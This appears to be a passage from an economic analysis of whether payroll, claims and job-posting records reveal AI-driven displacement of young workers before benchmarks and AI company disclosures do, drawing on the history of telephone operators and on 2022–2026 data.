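Automation did displace telephone operators, who connected calls by hand in the early twentieth century. The job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used census records to study what happened.

AT&T replaced its manual switchboards one city at a time, which gave Feigenbaum and Gross many separate tests. After a city converted, the number of young women working as operators there fell by roughly 50% to 80%. Cities that still had manual switchboards had no such fall, so a national recession or a general change in women's work couldn't have caused it.

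The number of US telephone operators rose from about 190,000 in 1920 to about 250,000 in 1930 because Americans were making many more calls. Someone who watched only this national total would have missed the harm from automatic switching for years.

Later groups of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for the lost operator jobs. But ten years later, women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women in other cities to be in lower-paid work or out of work. In today's payroll data, by contrast, beginners have fared worse than experienced workers, who have mostly kept their jobs.

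### The same checks on today's evidence

Each past case suggests a question to ask about young workers in AI-exposed jobs:

| Check | What it would have shown then | Result for AI-exposed jobs now |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fall begin before the supposed cause? | Programming jobs fell during the dot-com crash | Yes, postings fell from spring 2022 |
| Does the fall remain when similar occupations are combined? | Software jobs as a whole were stable | Yes, it holds across the two most exposed fifths of occupations |
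| Do high scores predict which occupations shrink? | Often not, for offshoring and automation | Partly; young people's employment rose in fewer of the most exposed occupations than of the least exposed |
| Is demand for the product growing enough to offset the lost work? | New branches kept tellers employed | Unknown for most occupations |
| Does the fall follow adoption from place to place? | Operators' jobs disappeared city by city | Mixed; in Denmark, Bonin and colleagues find lower employment at firms that adopted AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard find no change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots |

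In US states where people use Claude more heavily, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen more. On this point, the evidence for AI is stronger than the evidence behind the offshoring alarm. It is weaker than the telephone evidence on timing, because states did not adopt AI on known dates as cities did with automatic switching.

The lesson from Google Flu Trends is to compare any explanation with a simple forecast. If the gap between the most and least exposed jobs had kept falling at its pace between mid-2020 and November 2022, it would have dropped another 19 points by June 2026. It actually dropped about 18, so a straight-line forecast that ignored ChatGPT would have been off by only about one point.

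In 2022, however, it would have seemed more sensible to expect the gap to settle at its pre-pandemic level, and that forecast would have been wrong by about 18 points. The reversal of a boom normally stops once the boom has unwound, and a straight-line trend doesn't explain why this one continued. AI and remote work are both possible reasons. To tell them apart, we would have to separately track jobs that one has affected and the other hasn't, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

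## Whether the records move before benchmarks and company claims

Even if AI caused part of the fall in young people's employment, payroll records would be a poor early warning if benchmark scores or company statements showed the same thing first. Checking this means comparing when each signal appeared, starting with how long a new AI capability takes to affect a published labor statistic.

### From release to published figure

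A developer can publish a benchmark score before customers can use the model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, but did not release the model until April 2025. Labor records take much longer to change, because an employer first has to buy the tool, reorganize work around it and hire fewer people. Someone then has to analyze and publish the payroll data that show the lower headcount.

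ChatGPT has been available long enough to show the whole sequence:

| Step | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 0 |
| Other companies can build it into their software | March 2023 | 4 |
| OpenAI launches a business version with data protection | August 2023 | 9 |
| Payroll employment falls noticeably in exposed jobs, after adjusting for changes at each firm | During 2024 | 14–25 |
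| The Stanford study first reports the fall | August 2025 | 33 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the 2024 date before their August 2026 revision, and AI may not have caused the whole decline. The last step took at least eight months because nobody was publishing such figures regularly. ADP's dashboard now publishes them in about three weeks. At that speed, the total would have been between 15 and 26 months instead of 33. The rest of the time passes inside firms, so faster publication can't shorten it.

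Even a quick adopter's staffing cuts would take most of a year after an AI release to show up in the records. Suppose a developer releases an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) in January, and it can process simple insurance claims. An insurer buys it in March, rebuilds its claims process by August and, from September, replaces only half of the claims staff who leave. If 3% leave each month, the department is 1.5% smaller after one month and 4.4% smaller after three. The November figure reaches the dashboard in late December. The fall would be visible in national data only if many insurers did the same at about the same time.

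### How long each source takes to publish

The California Employment Development Department lists its release dates in advance. For the months from June to December 2026, the claims figures come out 12 to 23 days after the month ends. The other sources range from a few days to almost a year:

| Source | Delay after the period ends | Example | Detail by occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official monthly payrolls | 4 days | November 2026 figures on December 4 | No |
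| Indeed postings index | About 5 days | September 18 figure available by September 23 | By sector |
| National initial claims | 5 days | Weekly | No |
| California claims by AI exposure | 12–23 days | October 2026 figures on November 12 | Yes, grouped by exposure |
| ADP dashboard | About 3 weeks | June 2026 figures by July 22 | Yes |
| Linked wage files (LEHD) | 4–6 months | Quarterly | No |
| Research on Lightcast postings | About 11 months | June 2025 data in a May 2026 paper | Yes |

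The official payroll figure counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so it is about three weeks old when it comes out. The 11-month lag for Lightcast includes the time researchers needed to analyze the texts, and a subscriber could count recent postings much sooner.

When firms take a year or more to reorganize, the difference between a five-day and a three-week delay in the data hardly matters. The linked wage files have a delay of four to six months, which matters more, so they are better for checking a signal than for finding one.

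### Software development and customer service, by date

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems that users reported in open-source software. A fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. According to *The November Revolution*, a chapter of an online book about AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the test, in August 2025, and the best models were close to 80% by late November.

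Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it has little room left to show improvement, so newer measures use longer tasks. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure.

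The best-known customer service benchmark is τ-bench, released in June 2024 by Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents. A model talks to a simulated customer of a shop or airline, and has to follow the company's rules and update its records correctly. The best models at the time completed fewer than half the tasks.

Here are the main dates for both occupations:

| | Software development | Customer service |
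|---|---|---|
| Early AI tools at work | June 2022: GitHub Copilot becomes publicly available | Late 2020: a software firm starts giving support staff an assistant built on GPT-3 |
| General chatbot | November 2022: ChatGPT | November 2022: ChatGPT |
| Benchmark scores | SWE-bench: 4.4% in 2023, 71.7% in December 2024, nearly 80% in November 2025 | τ-bench: under 50% in June 2024 |
| Tools that handle whole tasks | February 2025: Claude Code | Early 2024: an AI assistant at the payments company Klarna |
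| Company figures | October 2024: Google reports that AI generates over a quarter of its new code | February 2024: Klarna reports that AI handles two-thirds of its customer service chats |
| First fall in payroll employment of workers aged 22–25 | Late 2022 to early 2023 | Late 2022 to early 2023 |
| First publication of that fall | August 2025 | August 2025 |

No administrative record gave the public an earlier warning than benchmarks or company claims in either occupation. The Stanford study came out eight months after the 71.7% score on SWE-bench and 18 months after Klarna's announcement.

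The underlying payroll figures started to fall earlier, when the best models could solve fewer than one in twenty SWE-bench problems, but interest rates probably explain much of that early fall. If the ADP dashboard had existed in early 2023, it would have appeared far ahead of the benchmark, but blaming AI for the fall would have been a false alarm, even though AI tools later became capable of much more of the work.

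Freelance job posts, which are private data, are a better candidate for a real lead. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by about 21% relative to manual work. Researchers had not yet published SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in large programs. Many freelance coding jobs are much easier than that, such as writing a script or a simple web page. On HumanEval, an older test of short programming problems, GPT-4 already scored 67% in March 2023. The freelance posts therefore led the harder benchmark but not the easier one, so researchers comparing a record with a benchmark should choose a benchmark whose tasks resemble the work in those jobs.

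ADP payroll data led national statistics on young workers in particular occupations. The official household survey is still too small to measure them well, and the larger annual survey showed no clear gap through 2024. If AI accounts for part of the gap, the ADP records showed it before official figures could.

### What AI companies disclose about their own work

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own tools, so their disclosures should show substitution sooner than national data. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave the share of code written by Claude as 80%. By late October, after Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put it at 90%. The later figure deserves more trust than an ordinary company announcement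 because companies can be sued over false statements in securities filings.

But the share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of engineers it replaces. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI cuts that time to zero by writing all of it. Each engineer can then do 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much work, so the company could do the same work with 40% fewer engineers. The saving would be smaller if engineers had to spend more time checking code, which The Next Web reports has happened at Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck.

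OpenAI has published a more direct measure, how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers its research staff. These are the main estimates of the share of tasks that agents finished without help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026):

| How long the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
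|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If they learned to hand over only tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users.

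According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company's typical researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. Until June, all the agents in the research organization together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day for October. Running time doesn't measure output, however, and in the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

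The September report also describes a change that no payroll file would record. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Fewer people came as agents got better at fixing such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. AI took over part of those employees' work, and they moved on to improving other systems.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an outside assessor, instead used performance on clearly defined benchmark tasks. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that help from AI probably explained most of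 the increase. The Rundown AI cautions that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most useful.

These disclosures are the earliest good evidence that AI is doing skilled work inside companies. They may not represent other employers, and Anthropic acknowledges that its engineers are privileged, with early access to new tools and jobs in a stable field.

### Hiring at the same companies

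Anthropic's workforce has grown by an average of more than 8% a month while Claude has taken over most of the company's coding. Headcount rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

Demand explains how both could happen. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. At the old ratio, the company would need roughly 25,000 people to bring in the same revenue. The gap between that number and its actual headcount doesn't measure the jobs that AI replaced, though, because an AI company can sell much more of an existing model without hiring many more people. It needs more computers instead, and Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on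 computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as on staff.

OpenAI is still recruiting too. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks the company's job board, listed 749 open roles on August 21, 2026. Five of the ten roles open longest were for software engineers, and one of those had been open for almost three years. These long-open listings may be standing advertisements rather than single vacancies, so the count doesn't show how many people OpenAI hired.

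OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value agents highly relative to colleagues. The Rundown AI reports that the company surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents could replace many people at OpenAI if the amount of work were fixed. Because the work keeps growing, the payrolls of these two companies alone would show no sign of substitution.

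### Faster measures of use

Three kinds of data can show that people are using AI before it affects employment.

Usage logs record the tasks people give a particular AI system. The company that runs the system can see them immediately, while everyone else waits for a report. Anthropic released its Economic Index reports in March and September 2025 and in January and April 2026. In the January report, it added data on how often Claude succeeds at tasks, which helps separate successful automation from attempts. As Anthropic acknowledges, data like these are concentrated in a few labs, and outside researchers are mostly limited to the questions the labs choose to ask. Anthropic has tried letting three outside institutions run their own studies of Claude's usage data.

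The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes about 2.6 million public code contributions a week on the software platform GitHub, or 4.5% of the public total. That implies about 58 million public contributions a week, out of 275 million in total. Almost four-fifths are therefore private, including most of the code companies write for themselves, so the 4.5% figure could differ greatly from the share of agent-written code at ordinary employers.

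Developers also publish user counts, usually when they have something to promote. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026), which announced $110 billion of new investment, reported 1.6 million weekly users of its coding agent Codex, more than triple the number at the start of the year. It doesn't give the number who were professional programmers.

Business spending, such as the payments Ramp records, is closer to substitution, because a company that pays for a tool every month probably uses it. The amounts also help show how workers use it. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000 but that Claude Enterprise users outside coding average less than $75 a month. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, or about $50,000 a month. The typical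 office user's bill is consistent with using a chatbot for help with letters and summaries. An agent working all day would usually cost far more, so a sharp rise in spending per office worker would be a useful early sign of substitution.

The Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey covers all kinds of employers, including those that don't use Ramp or Claude, but it reports the share of firms using AI and counts each firm equally, regardless of size. The question originally covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The Bureau later widened it to any business function, so part of the rise since 2023 comes from the new wording.

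About 55% of US workers surveyed use AI for at least one activity at work, compared with about 20% of firms, according to Census figures cited in *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026). Large employers are more likely to use AI, and many workers use it without their employer's encouragement. Lorica also cites Google usage data in which people use AI for about 21% of tasks in the median occupation with any recorded use, and for more than three-quarters of tasks in only about 3% of occupations. The 3% figure would be worth tracking over time, because an employer can cut a job more easily when AI covers most of its tasks.

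| Measure | How soon outsiders see it | Identifies the employer? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Every few months | Not in published data | Covers one company's product |
| Business spending | Within weeks if the payment firm publishes | Yes, to the payment firm | Misses free tools and use without payment |
| Census survey | Every two weeks | Yes, to the Census Bureau | Doesn't measure how much work AI does |

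All three should move before payroll records, since firms have to use a tool before it can replace anyone. But use can rise a lot while employment stays stable, as the Danish survey of chatbot users showed.

### Where records could lead and where they must lag

Administrative records have the best chance of moving before benchmarks and company claims when a firm deploys AI privately. For example, one firm introduced an AI customer service assistant in late 2020. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied its use among about 5,000 support workers and found that it raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 14%, and by 34% for the least experienced. They published the study in April 2023. If the firm had cut hiring, its payroll records would have shown the drop much earlier. They wouldn't have shown the cause, though, and one firm is far too small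 to stand out in national data.

Outsourcing can keep such a change out of even the firm's own records. Klarna buys most of its customer service from contractors, so when its AI assistant took over chats, it took work from people on other companies' payrolls, possibly in other countries. This is a reason to count all customer service workers, not only those at firms that use AI. Lorica reports that call center employment was well below its earlier trend in several countries by August 2026, although causes other than AI may have contributed.

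Records are also valuable where benchmarks overstate how reliable AI is at work. τ-bench found that when a leading model attempted the same retail task eight times, it succeeded in all eight less than a quarter of the time. Suppose an agent processes 80% of insurance claims correctly, but staff have to check every claim because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. If checking a claim takes a third as long as processing it, and staff redo the 20% that are wrong, the work per claim falls to 0.33 + 0.20, or 53% of what it was. The firm therefore saves 47% of the labor rather than 80%. If it also loses customers over errors, it may save nothing.

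In 2025, Klarna's chief executive said that the quality of customer service had suffered and that the company was recruiting people again. A benchmark or press release from early 2024 would have overstated the effect on jobs, and correcting that impression required later hiring data. In such cases, labor records are useful mainly as a check on earlier claims.

A long lag is more likely when a firm has to change more than its software. A hospital that wants AI to handle billing has to connect it to patient records, get legal approval and decide who answers for mistakes. Even at OpenAI, where staff had early access and could change their own tools, agents didn't overtake people in hours worked until the middle of 2026. Most employers have neither advantage, and their payrolls can't show substitution until they finish reorganizing, however well the model scored at release. Some firms may cut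 hiring earlier because they expect to need fewer people, but those cuts are an early sign of substitution only if the tool works as they hope.

### Agents and earlier chatbots

Agents should replace labor more easily than chatbots, because an agent can open files, run programs and continue until it finishes a task, while a chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to use the answer. Coding agents were on sale in early 2025 but improved sharply toward the end of the year. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described the models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as an inflection point at which many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable.

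Payroll data so far show no break matching the improvement in agents. If the gap for young workers in exposed jobs had kept widening at its pace up to July 2025, it would have reached about 20% by June 2026, or more than 23% if agents had doubled that pace from December 2025. It reached 19%. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but the data cover only seven months after the improvement, too few to reveal much about a smaller or slower one. Software job postings on Indeed even rose after Claude Code's launch.

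The exposure scores could help separate the two technologies. Chatbots can do the tasks that get full credit in the beta score, while agents come with much of the extra software that the half-credit tasks require. For the invented insurance claims coordinator, chatbot tasks make up 11/40 of the job by importance, or 28%, and agent tasks make up 16/40, or 40%. Researchers could estimate both effects for each month:

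change in employment = a + b(t) × C + c(t) × A + e

Researchers could try to separate the effects of chatbots and agents by estimating how employment varies with the share of an occupation's tasks that a chatbot can speed up and with the share that needs extra software. If chatbots reduced employment, the first relationship should turn negative from 2023 or 2024. If agents did, the second should turn negative only after 2025. The main studies of payroll, wage and claims records don't make this split. It would be imperfect, because many office jobs have large shares of both kinds of task and because agents also do the chatbot tasks better.

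Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, offers another way to divide the work. Execution means producing a first version, such as a draft or a calculation, and evaluation means judging whether it is right. Gan scored all 19,265 O*NET tasks on this basis. The labor needed per unit of output is

H = e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of execution tasks, s is the human labor each one still needs and r is the human labor each evaluation task needs. In Gan's example, s starts at 1 and r is 0.5. If AI cuts s by 10%, total labor falls by 7.5% in an occupation with 60% execution tasks and by 5.7% in one with 40%. Agents that do the work and leave people to check it should therefore hurt execution-heavy jobs most.

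Gan found that employment had grown more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. The data end in 2025, which is too early to test the effect of agents, but the existing gap is a baseline that any future estimate of that effect will have to exceed.

Firm-level data would give a clearer answer. Payment records can distinguish chatbot subscriptions from coding agent charges, at least when the vendor bills them separately. Researchers could then compare firms that moved from chatbots to agents in early 2026 with similar firms that kept only chatbots. They would still have to account for growing firms adopting first, which has distorted other studies of AI adoption.

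### What labor data add to forecasts of AI progress

Labor data provide little evidence about what the next model will be able to do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can now do most junior programming work. Interest rates and remote work could also reduce young programmers' employment, so the forecaster puts the probability of a fall at 60% if AI can do the work and 50% if it can't. Seeing the fall raises the forecaster's estimate from 50% to only about 55%. A good test of those tasks might have a 90% chance of producing a high score if AI can do the work and a 20% chance if it can't, so a high score would raise the estimate to about 82%.

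The records also reflect the effects of older models. Agents' success rate on 4- to 8-hour tasks at OpenAI rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. If firms take a year to change their hiring after buying a tool, payroll figures for October 2026 reflect what AI could do in October 2025, before the jump in coding agents' abilities. Stable employment today is therefore weak evidence that current models can't replace people.

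Labor data are much more useful than benchmarks for forecasting how quickly a capability will affect the economy. Benchmarks don't measure whether employers trust a model, whether it is worth the cost or whether cheaper output creates more work. Those questions also matter for forecasting AI progress, since some forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal that effect and that evidence from inside AI companies is needed. Payroll counts at those companies add only a little, because a lab can automate much of its research and still hire more people.

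Repeated measurements could show whether the delay between an advance in AI and its effect on payrolls is getting shorter. The firm-adjusted payroll decline became noticeable 14 to 25 months after ChatGPT's release. If the effect of agents takes as long to appear after their improvement in November 2025, it should be noticeable between January and December 2027. A new break in the ADP data before 2027, concentrated in tasks that need an agent and at firms that pay for one, would be evidence that employers now adopt AI faster than they did in 2023.
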